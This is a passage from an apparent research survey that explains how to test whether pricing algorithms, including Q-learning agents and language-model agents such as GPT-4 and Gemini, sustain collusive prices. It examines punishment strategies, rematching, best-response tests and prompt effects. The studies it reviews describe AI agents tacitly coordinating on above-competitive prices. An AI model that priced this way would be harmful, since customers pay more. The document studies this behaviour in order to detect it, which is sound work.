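The size of the loss also depends on how profit is measured. In raw profits, the loss in the example is only 15 percent, because firms still earn substantial profits at the Nash price. Eschenbaum and colleagues applied the formula to the profit gain. When they matched agents with rivals whose costs differed from those in training, they found an average loss of 72 percent. The remaining profits went mainly to the firm with the lower cost, so they were not necessarily a sign of coordination.

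### Agents that cannot see their rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained agents that could observe only their own last price. In the settings with higher costs, these agents also reached high profits in training. This time, rematching the agents or restarting the original pairs from a random state made almost no difference to profits. Letting the rematched agents continue to learn lowered their profits.

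Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. They suggest that the larger state let agents overfit to their partners, whereas the smaller one forced them to learn simpler patterns. The lesson they see for competition policy is that firms might make collusion work in real markets by coordinating on how they design their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own.

The result tells us less about punishment than the word "collusion" suggests. The sequence of prices that a frozen agent of this type charges depends only on its own starting price. A new partner cannot change that sequence, so we should expect high prices to survive. For the same reason, the agent cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and neither could Courthoud's self-punishing algorithms.

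A low joint policy correlation can mean that an agent's rule works with many partners, or that the agent, like CCCC, doesn't respond to partners at all. In the apple-collecting game, for example, independent behaviour produced almost no loss.

### Results against scripted opponents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each of their 2,048 agents against nine scripted opponents. The agents' price index averaged 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that no opponent, cooperative or punishing, restored the high prices of the original pairs.

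However, high prices would have been a mistake against these two constant opponents. Against a constant Nash price, a firm does best by charging about the Nash price. Against a constant monopoly price, it does best by charging 1.66 forever, since the rival never retaliates. An index of 0.22 is a price of about 1.57, which would earn 0.40 per period against that rival, compared with 0.3375 at the monopoly price. The agents' low prices were therefore close to the most profitable response in both cases, so they don't show whether the agents could support high prices with a rival that responds.

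Grim trigger does respond. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started it at a cooperative price so that it was not already punishing the agents. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) had undercut it. It then charged the Nash price permanently, and the agents never returned to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

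That conclusion is reasonable, since a frozen table cannot learn that a new rival punishes permanently. But the result is weaker evidence about whether the agents punish. Suppose the firm from run A that aims for 1.78 meets a grim-trigger opponent that aims for 1.93. The firm's rule treats 1.93 as a deviation, so the firm charges 1.47 and triggers the opponent's punishment. It would have counted among the 77 percent even though it really does punish.

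An evaluator could avoid this by starting the opponent from each agent's own settled prices. But if an agent had settled on a constant price, the test would be trivial, because both would hold their prices. The evaluator can find out whether an agent punishes only if the scripted opponent undercuts. The opponent could charge the old partner's price for a few periods, undercut for one, five or fifty periods, and then return to the old price. The evaluator would record how the agent's price changes and whether the opponent earned more than it would have by keeping the old price throughout.

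### Opponents that adapt

A stranger with a fixed policy can fail to cooperate with a real punisher just because the two follow different conventions. A best-responding opponent avoids this problem by adapting to the agent's convention. Its best reply to each punisher is to charge the price that firm aims for, which is 1.78 for one and 1.70 for the other. Its best reply to a firm that always charges 1.78 is to undercut it forever. This test separates the two punishers from a firm that merely keeps its price high, whereas an ordinary rematch would make the punishers look worse.

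Luo and colleagues applied this test to 1,000 policies from 500 training runs. They calculated the best reply to each policy and recorded what both firms then earned, averaged over all starting states. If several replies were equally good for the opponent, they chose the one that was worst for the tested policy. With four prices to choose from, the policies fell into three groups:

- **Competitive** policies charged low prices with their training partner but were hard to exploit.
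- **Naively collusive** policies earned high profits with their training partner and low profits against a best-responding opponent.
- **Robustly collusive** policies earned high profits with both.

Against the robustly collusive group, an opponent free to choose any plan still kept prices high. It would have undercut if that had been more profitable, so these policies must respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. This is better evidence that an individual agent can deter undercutting than any price war between two agents trained together.

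Luo and colleagues nevertheless report no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs. They call a threat credible only if punishing is also the best choice for the firm that does it, which deterrence alone doesn't require. The three groups were clearly separate only with four prices. With fifteen, they sorted policies into the top, middle and bottom thirds of a ranking, so "robustly collusive" is a relative label in that case.

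In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons an agent may fail with strangers: training never produced a good policy, a good policy breaks down in unfamiliar states, or the agents' conventions really conflict. To separate the last two, they had agents from different training runs play Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare meals in a shared kitchen, and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained again with its usual partner, in episodes that started from the saved states, so it met the situations that strangers cause without training with a stranger.

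In one kitchen, training partners had scored 199 and strangers 138. After training with the extra states, the scores were 200 and 193, so unfamiliar states had caused most of the gap. In another kitchen, the strangers' score rose from 59 to 140, compared with 184 for training partners. Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which only one agent could see the recipe and had to signal it to the other. The extra states helped much less in these kitchens. In one of them, training partners scored 161 and strangers −55.

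In a pricing version, the evaluator would save the states that rematched pairs visit, train the original pairs further from those states, and then rematch the agents again. If the rematched agents could then sustain high prices, their main problem was probably inexperience in those states. If prices still collapsed even though a best-responding opponent kept them high, conflicting conventions would be the likelier cause. Because the extra training changes the policies, the evaluator would have to repeat the best-response test on the retrained agents before drawing either conclusion.

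## Varying the algorithm, its settings and the price grid

The result of a test on a frozen pair applies only to that pair. To find out how far it extends, an evaluator has to train new pairs, changing one condition at a time.

| What to vary | What the change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random seed | How much the outcome differs between otherwise identical runs |
| Learning rate and exploration decay | How often training finds a given strategy |
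| Discount factor δ | Whether high prices disappear where threats stop working |
| Price range | How much profit the firms would earn by pricing at random |
| Number of prices | Whether training was long enough for the size of the table |
| Training length | Whether prices were still moving when training stopped |
| Type of algorithm | Whether high prices depend on one way of learning |
| One firm's algorithm only | Whether both firms have to make the same choice |

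### Counting runs

When den Boer and colleagues raised δ towards 1 in the two-price game, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero. They point out that the profit gain Δ need not fall with it, because firms can keep charging the high price without any threat. An evaluator who plotted only Δ could therefore miss the change in strategies.

At each setting, the evaluator should therefore report both the average and the number of runs that meet a criterion written down in advance. One possible criterion is that neither firm can gain more than 1 percent from any deviation.

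Frick writes that one-period deviations were unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations, so that high prices were mutual best responses. But the 36 percent is a share of 200 tests, one for each of the two firms in 100 runs. High prices can be mutual best responses only in runs where deviating was unprofitable for both firms. The share of such runs could be anywhere from 0 to 36 percent, and it would be about 13 percent if the two firms' results were independent.

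Small samples make such counts imprecise. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated each experiment 20 times. If 8 of 20 runs meet a criterion, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is 22 to 61 percent. If 400 of 1,000 runs meet it, the interval is 37 to 43 percent.

### Learning rate, exploration and noise

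The learning rate α affects how often training reaches the equilibria, but not which pairs of policies are equilibria. In the two-price game, den Boer and colleagues found that 28 percent of runs ended in win-stay-lose-shift at α = 0.05, 50 percent at 0.10 and 34 percent at 0.25. How fast exploration faded mattered more. When it faded a hundred times faster, the share of runs in either collusive equilibrium fell from 46 to 1 percent.

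Too much exploration can also prevent collusion. Den Boer and colleagues tried a constant exploration rate of 10 percent and found much less collusion, although both collusive equilibria exist at that rate when δ = 0.95. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, report a similar pattern in a market where firms choose quantities and remember one period. They let exploration fall to a final rate of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and the algorithms cooperated less when the final rate was higher.

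Abada and colleagues recommend ruling out insufficient exploration before looking for genuine collusion. In their analysis of Q-learning without memory in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can get locked in if exploration fades too quickly, but not if exploration stays constant.

The advice is sound, but the result for algorithms with memory has two possible explanations. Exploration gives a firm more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable. It also makes the rival's punishments less reliable and triggers more of them by accident, which can undermine an effective threat. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by having the algorithms explore for much longer while still letting the exploration rate fall to zero. Werner's slowest runs did this, and only 2 percent of them ended in policies without punishment.

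Another setting to vary is random noise in profits, which the standard market lacks. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, found that long-run prices were at the Nash level when this noise made price experiments uninformative.

Most studies also give both firms identical settings. When Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learning firms different learning rates, the faster learner tended to charge less and earn more, by a wide margin when the rates were 0.5 and 0.01. Averaging the two firms' results would hide this difference.

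### A price range that raises profits

The researcher chooses which prices the algorithms can charge, and this choice can raise profits before any learning takes place. The standard grid runs from 1.43 to 1.97, so random prices average 1.699, compared with a Nash price of 1.473. The price index for random pricing is therefore 0.50. Den Boer and colleagues calculated what two firms would earn by pricing at random on this grid and on three others:

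| Price range | Average price | Average profit | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 to 1.97 (standard) | 1.699 | 0.280 | 0.50 |
| 1.02 to 2.38 | 1.699 | 0.192 | −0.27 |
| 1.02 to 1.93 (centred on Nash) | 1.473 | 0.164 | −0.51 |
| 1.06 to 1.89 (centred on Nash) | 1.473 | 0.172 | −0.44 |

The first two ranges have the same average price, but a large profit gain on the narrower range becomes a loss on the wider one. Firms on the wider grid often charge prices near cost, which earn almost nothing, or prices so high that few customers buy. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the random benchmark separately for each grid, and for profits as well as prices.

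Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms have no obvious reason to choose a price range shifted above the Nash price unless they already know the demand or intend to price high. They also retrained the algorithms on a grid centred on the Nash price, with δ close to 1. As δ approached 1, Δ fell much more steeply than on the standard grid, where it stayed between 70 and 90 percent.

The price range can't explain the whole result of the 2020 experiment, because training raised Δ from about 0.50 to 0.85 on the same grid. A lower Δ on a centred grid is also hard to interpret, because that grid changes the learning problem as well as the starting point. It gives the algorithms more unprofitable prices to try and allows harsher punishments.

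Differences in price range also make studies harder to compare. Bichler and colleagues used the same demand formula with prices from 1.00 to 2.00. Random prices average 1.50, which is also the Nash price on their grid, so algorithms that had learned nothing would score a price index of about zero in their experiment and 0.50 in the standard one.

### Finer grids need longer training

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the standard range but divided it into more prices. They trained 1,024 pairs on each grid, for two million periods each time. The number of table entries grows with the cube of the number of prices, so each entry received far fewer updates on the finer grids:

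| Prices | Table entries | Average updates per entry | Mean price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

They had predicted this decline. They argue that a finer grid spreads the same exploration over more states, so the pair has less opportunity to build a path back to high prices. They add that prices stayed above the Nash level even on the finest grid.

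The remaining markup probably has little to do with coordination. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, almost exactly the most profitable price against a rival that chooses at random. If the tables started with the values used in the 2020 experiment, this price had the highest value in every state before training began. With 200 prices, most table entries were never updated. The index also varied little between pairs on the two finest grids, with a standard deviation below 0.003, as expected if the firms were still largely following their starting tables.

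The sweep therefore changes both the number of prices and the amount of training per entry. A fairer comparison would give each entry the same number of updates. This would take about 74 million periods with 50 prices, which is feasible, but about 4.7 billion with 200.

Longer memories create the same problem. Deng and colleagues found that prices fell when Q-learning firms remembered two or three periods of both firms' prices instead of one. But the longer memories expand the Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 760,000 and then 171 million, and the researchers trained the firms for one million periods in every case. Prices may therefore have fallen because the firms had too little training, not because they learned more about the market.

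### Profits that arrive too late

Even a working threat may be of no use to a firm if learning it takes too long. The horizon of 165 periods that den Boer and colleagues set against the long training time comes from this formula:

$$T_\delta = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\pi_{\min}/(1000\,\pi_{\max})\right)}{\ln \delta} \right\rceil$$

In the standard market, the lowest possible profit in a period is 0.0911 and the highest is 0.4270. Even with the fastest exploration decay in the 2020 experiment, an algorithm makes less than one non-random choice on average in the first 165 periods. Nearly all the profit that counts therefore comes from random pricing, and the price range determines how large that profit is.

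Increasing δ gives later profits more weight. At δ = 0.99998, the formula gives a horizon of about 420,000 periods, which is roughly when the fastest runs settle. But den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning then becomes worse at learning collusive strategies, even when exploration decays more slowly. They suggest that the correct table entries become too large for training to reach in time.

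In the update worked through earlier, with δ = 0.95, the high price needed 22 lucky coincidences to overtake the low price in the state where both firms had charged the high price. With starting values calculated the same way, it would need 32 at δ = 0.99 and 60 at δ = 0.9999.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem of slow learning and suggested several ways around it, including offline training, very short pricing periods and faster algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues replied that a firm cannot learn its customers' demand offline. A program can practise Go by itself because the rules are known, but a pricing algorithm has to learn from actual sales. Offline training would therefore help only if the simulated market resembled the real one closely enough.

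Short periods weaken the horizon argument more than this reply suggests. If a firm changes its prices every hour, 165 periods last about a week, and few firms ignore everything they will earn after that. A firm that discounts profits by 5 percent a year has an hourly δ of about 0.999994 and a horizon of roughly 1.5 million periods. It could still run an algorithm with δ set to 0.95, as a technical setting rather than a measure of its own patience.

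Such a firm would still have to wait a long time, since a million hourly periods last 114 years. The strongest objection is therefore the amount of real time Q-learning needs and the profit the firm would lose in the meantime. On a grid centred on the Nash price, it would earn about a quarter less than the Nash profit while both firms priced mostly at random.

### Faster learning with neural networks

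To shorten the training time, Frick used a soft actor-critic algorithm, which has two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates the value of each price in each state, and the actor sets prices based on those estimates. Updating a neural network also changes the estimates for similar prices and states, which a Q-learning update does not do. The algorithm can also learn to explore more in some states than in others.

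Frick trained 100 pairs of firms for 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly pricing. The final profit gain ranged from about 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.30. With three firms, the profit gain reached about 0.25 in the same time, and 30 percent of deviations were unprofitable, compared with 36 percent for two firms. With four firms, learned punishments made a sizeable share of deviations unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

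These profits are lower than random pricing would produce. Frick gives a benchmark of 0.40 for uniform random pricing, but the demand formula gives about 0.52 for two firms that draw prices independently and evenly from his range. Only about one in ten of his runs ended above 0.50, so few clearly beat random pricing.

The agents may still have learned something. Profits fell towards the Nash level before rising, so the final profits were not simply left over from early random pricing. Two firms that steadily charge about 1.56 also have a Δ of 0.30, and punishment could in principle support that price, just as it could support a higher one. The random benchmark helps show whether training raised profits, but an evaluator still has to force deviations to find out why prices are high.

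Longer training did not clearly make punishment more common in Frick's runs. The share of deviations that were unprofitable was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, fell to 29 percent, and ended at 36 percent, and the confidence intervals for the first and last figures overlap. The early figure probably reflects low prices rather than learned threats, so an evaluator should track the size of the possible gain from deviating during training, not only whether it is positive.

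Frick's faster algorithm addresses only part of the horizon argument. It cuts training time from more than a century of hourly pricing to a few years, but the firms would compete close to the Nash level for part of that time. They also could not be sure that a given run would end with high prices or a working threat.

### Conflicting results from deep reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, reached a profit gain of more than 0.80 within about 5,000 periods in Frick's market. This gain came from unconditional high prices, although PPO would look more collusive than soft actor-critic if judged by speed and profit alone.

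Deng and colleagues found nearly the opposite with PPO. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network and learns from randomly selected past periods. Q-learning ran for one million periods and the other two for 100,000. The average profit gains in three markets were roughly:

| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
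| Standard logit demand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All customers choose the cheaper firm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, with limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The two PPO experiments use the same demand formula and nearly the same price range, but Deng and colleagues restricted PPO to 15 prices, whereas Frick's algorithms set prices on a continuous scale. The results may also describe different stages of training. An unconditional high price is easy to exploit, so PPO might raise prices quickly and start undercutting later. Running both versions for 100,000 periods and plotting profit throughout would test this explanation.

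Deng and colleagues attribute the low prices to the way the deep algorithms learn. Q-learning updates its table after every period and can settle quickly on whatever has recently been profitable. DQN learns from randomly selected past periods, which breaks up sequences of recent periods, and PPO avoids large changes to its policy. These explanations are plausible, but Frick's results cast doubt on a general rule that deep reinforcement learning leads to competition. His soft actor-critic algorithm also learns from stored past periods, yet it raised prices in many runs. An evaluator could test the DQN explanation directly by making DQN learn from recent periods in order and changing nothing else.

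Algorithms without memory give a clearer comparison, because they cannot punish a rival for its earlier prices. Bichler and colleagues tested four such algorithms. Three of them priced close to the Nash level when paired with a copy of themselves. The fourth, a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm, reached high prices against its copy, but results varied widely between runs. When two different algorithms were paired, prices were near the Nash level, or only slightly above it when the upper confidence bound algorithm met one with random exploration.

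They also proved a general result for "mean-based" algorithms, which almost never choose an action whose average past reward is clearly below that of another. In their standard pricing markets, these algorithms eventually charge the Nash price or one close to it, even if profits are noisy and the firms start at different times. High prices among memoryless algorithms therefore depend on how the algorithms explore and update, as well as on the market.

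### Choosing an algorithm to beat the rival

A firm is free to run a different algorithm from its rival. Den Boer and colleagues paired Q-learning with Exp3, a memoryless algorithm that makes a price exponentially more likely as its estimated total profit rises. At δ = 0.9999, they measured discounted profit over the first 84,516 periods, using the same scale as Δ:

| | Rival runs Exp3 | Rival runs Q-learning |
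|---|---|---|
| **Firm runs Exp3** | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **Firm runs Q-learning** | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival runs, but both earn less when both use Exp3 than when both use Q-learning. At δ = 0.95, the horizon is so short that the choice makes almost no difference.

This is a good argument against adopting Q-learning for its profits during training, but weaker evidence about the strategies that Q-learning eventually reaches. At the exploration rate in this experiment, a Q-learning firm still chooses its price at random about 71 percent of the time in period 84,516. Exp3 was therefore exploiting an algorithm that had not finished learning, and two Q-learning firms earned about as much as they would have from random pricing.

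Deng and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents for a million periods, then froze one agent from a pair and let a DQN or PPO agent learn against it for 100,000 periods. The frozen agents charged about 1.75 to 1.80 on average, while the new agents settled at about 1.60. Most of the new agents had a profit gain above 1, meaning they earned more than a firm in a perfect cartel. The frozen agents earned about the Nash profit.

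Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that deep reinforcement learning adapts better. But only one side could learn, so the contest is more informative as a test of the frozen agents. An effective punishment would have made lasting undercutting unprofitable, but these agents kept their prices high on average while their rivals undercut them. This supports the large best-response gains that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated for similar agents.

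The deep algorithms could exploit each other too. In one of Deng and colleagues' mixed experiments, DQN raised its price towards the monopoly level while PPO stayed near the Nash price and earned close to the monopoly profit. They conclude that using different algorithms makes collusion less likely. That may be right, but in this case customers of the firm using DQN still paid a high price, even though the firms weren't cooperating.

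In Abada and colleagues' quantity-setting market, an actor-critic algorithm consistently outperformed Q-learning. They also considered managers who choose their algorithms strategically. Since a more advanced algorithm can exploit Q-learning, a manager acting alone has a reason to switch to one, and the market can end up competitive. But the game has more than one equilibrium, and two managers might instead both stay with a simple algorithm that keeps profits high. Abada and colleagues suggest that this choice could itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

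The evaluator should therefore assess separately whether a trained policy deters its partner from undercutting and whether a firm would choose to run the algorithm that produced the policy. For example, two win-stay-lose-shift policies deter each other from undercutting even if no sensible firm would have accepted the years of training needed to reach them.

### What sensitivity means

High prices can disappear after a small change in the set-up even when a real threat sustains them, because a threat works only under particular conditions. Their disappearance therefore doesn't show that they were an artifact. In the two-price game, win-stay-lose-shift stops being an equilibrium when δ falls below about 0.27, or when firms with a δ of 0.95 choose at random more than 29 percent of the time. If a sweep found that collusion disappeared near those values, that would be evidence of a threat, because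 the threat stops working there.

The evaluator should therefore work out beforehand where a threat would fail, which is possible in the two-price game. In the full market, the evaluator can take a pair that passed the best-response test and recalculate the gain from deviating at other values of δ, without retraining. If newly trained pairs lose their high prices at values where the old threat would still work, the problem is that they didn't learn the threat, not that the threat would fail.

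At a learning rate of α = 0.05, only 28 percent of the two-price runs reached win-stay-lose-shift, compared with 50 percent at α = 0.10. But once both firms play this strategy, undercutting is equally unprofitable at either rate. The learning rate therefore affects how common the strategy is, and so how far the finding generalizes to other markets and algorithms, but it gives no reason to reclassify the 28 percent as artifacts.

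A result can also survive many changes without being strategic. Asker and colleagues' optimistic starting values produced high prices in all 100 runs, with algorithms that had no memory and could not punish anyone. An artifact built into the update rule or the price grid will appear with every seed.

A transplant experiment can help show whether a strategy is hard to learn under new conditions or doesn't work under them. The evaluator takes tables from a setting where collusion is common and continues training them in one where it is rare, such as the constant 10 percent exploration rate that den Boer and colleagues tried. If the high prices last and the pair still passes the deviation tests, the new setting mainly prevents algorithms from finding the strategy. If prices fall, the evaluator can compare the tables before and after to see whether the agents learned to undercut or whether random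 price cuts set off punishments from which the pair never recovered.

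## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A Q-learning agent learns to price by playing in the market, whereas a language model finishes its training before it sets its first price. In the usual set-up, a program prompts the model every period with a goal, the recent prices and profits, and any notes the model wrote earlier. The model replies with a price and new notes. Its weights stay the same, so it can adapt only through the prompt.

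Exploration schedules, learning rates and starting tables therefore cannot explain high prices, but other artifacts might. A change of wording in the prompt can move prices. Copies of one model may settle on the same price just because they are copies. The model's training data also includes text about cartels and price wars, so it may reproduce textbook behaviour that has little to do with its market. And because language models generate text partly at random, two runs from the same starting point can diverge for no strategic reason.

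The five claims are the same for language-model agents: prices above the Nash level, policies that respond to the rival, a specified deviation that loses money, mutual best replies, and behaviour that carries over to new partners.

### Two firms run by GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market from the 2020 experiment. Each model received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The prompt did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a computer program.

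Two prompts were each tested in 21 runs of 300 periods. One repeated the instruction to put profit first. The other encouraged risky experiments and included the point that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, a price index of 0.48. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

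Models with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, so the two prompts did not change this knowledge. Other wordings have even larger effects. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the Nash level, almost to cost. Firms that price below the Nash level are not maximising profit either, so a prompt can produce artificially low prices as well as high ones.

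Prices were still high when Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 0.43. The evidence for the first claim is therefore strong, at least for these prompts.

For the second claim, they estimated how each firm's price depended on both firms' prices one period earlier:

$$p_i^t = c_i + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \lambda\, p_{-i}^{t-1} + \text{error}$$

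Here $p_{-i}$ is the rival's price, and $c_i$ is a constant for each firm in each run. With the profit prompt, λ was 0.103 and γ was 0.484, while λ was only 0.022 with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues read the positive λ as a sign of rewards and punishments.

But a firm that ignores the future also lowers its price when its rival does, because its most profitable price falls. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran the same regression on an open model, gpt-oss-20b, prompted to count only the current period's profit. They found a λ of 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

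Even if GPT-4's whole coefficient reflected punishment, the average response would be too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both firms charge 1.775 and one cuts to 1.60 for a single period, which gains it 0.031. According to the estimates, its rival lowers its own price by about 0.018 in the next period, and this reduction then shrinks by roughly half each period. At δ = 0.95, the rival's response costs the first firm about 0.017, so it keeps nearly half its gain. GPT-4 could still be punishing only large cuts, which a regression on ordinary price movements would mostly miss.

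Fish and colleagues also ran a patience control, adding to the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is little evidence about threats, because Nash pricing works as a threat in this market for any δ above about 0.4, and the new wording is consistent with a much higher δ. It would be more useful to tell the model that future profit doesn't count at all.

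In another experiment, one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt. Both still priced above the Nash level, which is some evidence that high prices persist when the partner changes. The firm with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and it earned less than its rival. Since GPT-4 ran both firms, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different model.

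### Four firms run by different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed the models. Four firms competed for 200 periods in a larger version of the same market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used a cheap model from each of four providers, turned reasoning down to the lowest setting, and ran each of eleven combinations 20 times. Seven of them show the range:

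| Models running the four firms | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT markets show why an evaluator needs the price as well as the profit gain. In most of these runs, the price had drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The profit gain of −0.15, taken alone, would suggest fierce competition.

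Much of the pattern comes from the opening prices. Gemini firms opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude firms opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly levelled off. The opening price therefore acts somewhat like a starting value in Q-learning, and when the same model runs all four firms, they all start at the same price. An evaluator could replace the opening prices with lower ones and check whether the final prices are lower too.

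In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, the firms' opening price. Each firm earned 0.034 per period, less than half the Nash profit of 0.0815. By the demand formula, a firm that alone cut its price to 1.79 would have earned 0.54, about sixteen times as much. It would have been better off even if its rivals had responded with Nash pricing forever. The threat of Nash pricing therefore cannot explain a price of 3.00, and these firms were clearly not playing best replies.

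Lee did not force any deviations, but the firms sometimes undercut each other on their own. After period 30, Gemini firms lowered their price following 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude firms following 18 percent. In an average period, Gemini firms changed their price 8 percent of the time and Claude firms 3 percent, so they may be responding to their rival. But undercuts are probably more common in runs that haven't settled, where the firms would be changing prices anyway.

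Small undercuts often lasted. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. If the Gemini firms keep charging 1.85, the DeepSeek firms each earn about 5.5 percent more at 1.79 than they would by matching that price. That counts against the third claim for this pairing, at least for small, lasting undercuts.

The mixed markets also bear on the fifth claim, because a model's habits partly carried over to new partners. Markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle high, while two GPT firms were enough to keep most markets from settling. But these models met at the start of the run, so Lee's design does not test what happens when an established partner leaves. The results for each mix of models are also noisy. In the market with two Gemini and two GPT firms, the average profit gain was 0.05 over the first ten runs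 and 0.65 over the ten runs on the next day.

### Resuming a saved history

An evaluator can apply most of the earlier tests to language-model agents by saving the full text each agent has seen, the model version and the settings.

| Test for Q-learning agents | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Freeze the tables | Save both agents' histories and notes |
| Force a price cut | Resume the saved history twice, with one price changed in one copy |
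| Remove patience | Tell the model that only the current period's profit counts |
| Remove memory | Delete past prices and the agent's own notes |
| Rematch agents | Give one agent a new partner partway through |
| Compute a best reply | Play many scripted price plans against saved copies |
| Read the policy | Read the notes, then edit them and see whether the price changes |

A Q-learning agent with a frozen table has stopped learning, but a language model that resumes from a saved history reads about the forced price cut and can draw new conclusions from it. Its response may therefore be a punishment or an ordinary adjustment to a cheaper competitor.

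Tran and Yu designed their test to distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response. They copied a running market, cut one firm's price by 10 percent for a period in the copy, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. They calculated that a rival maximising only its current profit would usually follow by 30 to 40 percent of the cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment.

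Both versions used the same random seeds to limit the effect of chance. Tran and Yu checked how well this worked by running pairs of copies without any forced change. The two copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't guarantee that a seed gives the same output. Tests on commercial models therefore need many more repetitions.

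A further check multiplied all prices and costs by ten. This changes nothing about the market, so any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, should keep the same price index. The index moved in six of seven tests of open models. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it dropped from 0.85 to −0.09. These agents were probably responding more to the numbers in the prompt than to the market. Rescaling also helps guard against memorized answers, because many papers have published this market's prices and a model may have been trained on them.

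Of the open models, only Qwen3-32B followed a rival's cut by more than the baseline. It responded almost as strongly when the prompt told it to ignore future profit (0.48 per unit of the cut, compared with 0.51), so its response is poor evidence of a plan to protect later profits.

GPT-5.2 did better, matching a 10 percent cut in full (1.01 per unit of the cut, compared with a baseline of 0.37). The effect did not appear when the prompt told it to ignore future profit. This is the clearest evidence for the second claim in an untrained pricing agent. The response is also large enough to make undercutting unprofitable when both firms charge the monopoly price. A one-period cut of 10 percent gains the undercutting firm 0.068, but a rival that matches it once in the next period costs that firm 0.095 after discounting.

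Only two of Tran and Yu's eight GPT-5.2 sessions reached prices near the monopoly level, and the measured gains from undercutting were too noisy to show whether undercutting was profitable. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, but the difference was not significant. Their runs lasted 100 periods, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end. Fish and colleagues found a higher ratio, about 1.22, in runs three times as long.

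A model may have learned to match price cuts from a textbook instead of working out the strategy in this market. The response would still not be an artifact, because undercutting would lose money either way.

### When training happens in the market

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on the pricing game itself, which brings exploration back as a possible cause. They trained one group against a rival that copied the model's last price, and another against a rival that often undercut. When they then paired models from each group with copies of themselves, typical pairs looked almost identical:

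| Training rival | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut (in Nash profits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The first pair of firms had learned not to undercut each other, but neither firm would have punished the other for doing so, while firms in the second pair did punish undercutting. Both pairs charged about twice their cost in nearly every period, so no analysis of their price records could have told the two pairs apart.

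The threat was weak even in the second pair. Price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable, so the fourth claim does not hold for this pair. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. During training, a short price war would have earned the models more than matching did, but they tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training data, the models learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where they had been inserted.

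### Removing memory and replacing partners

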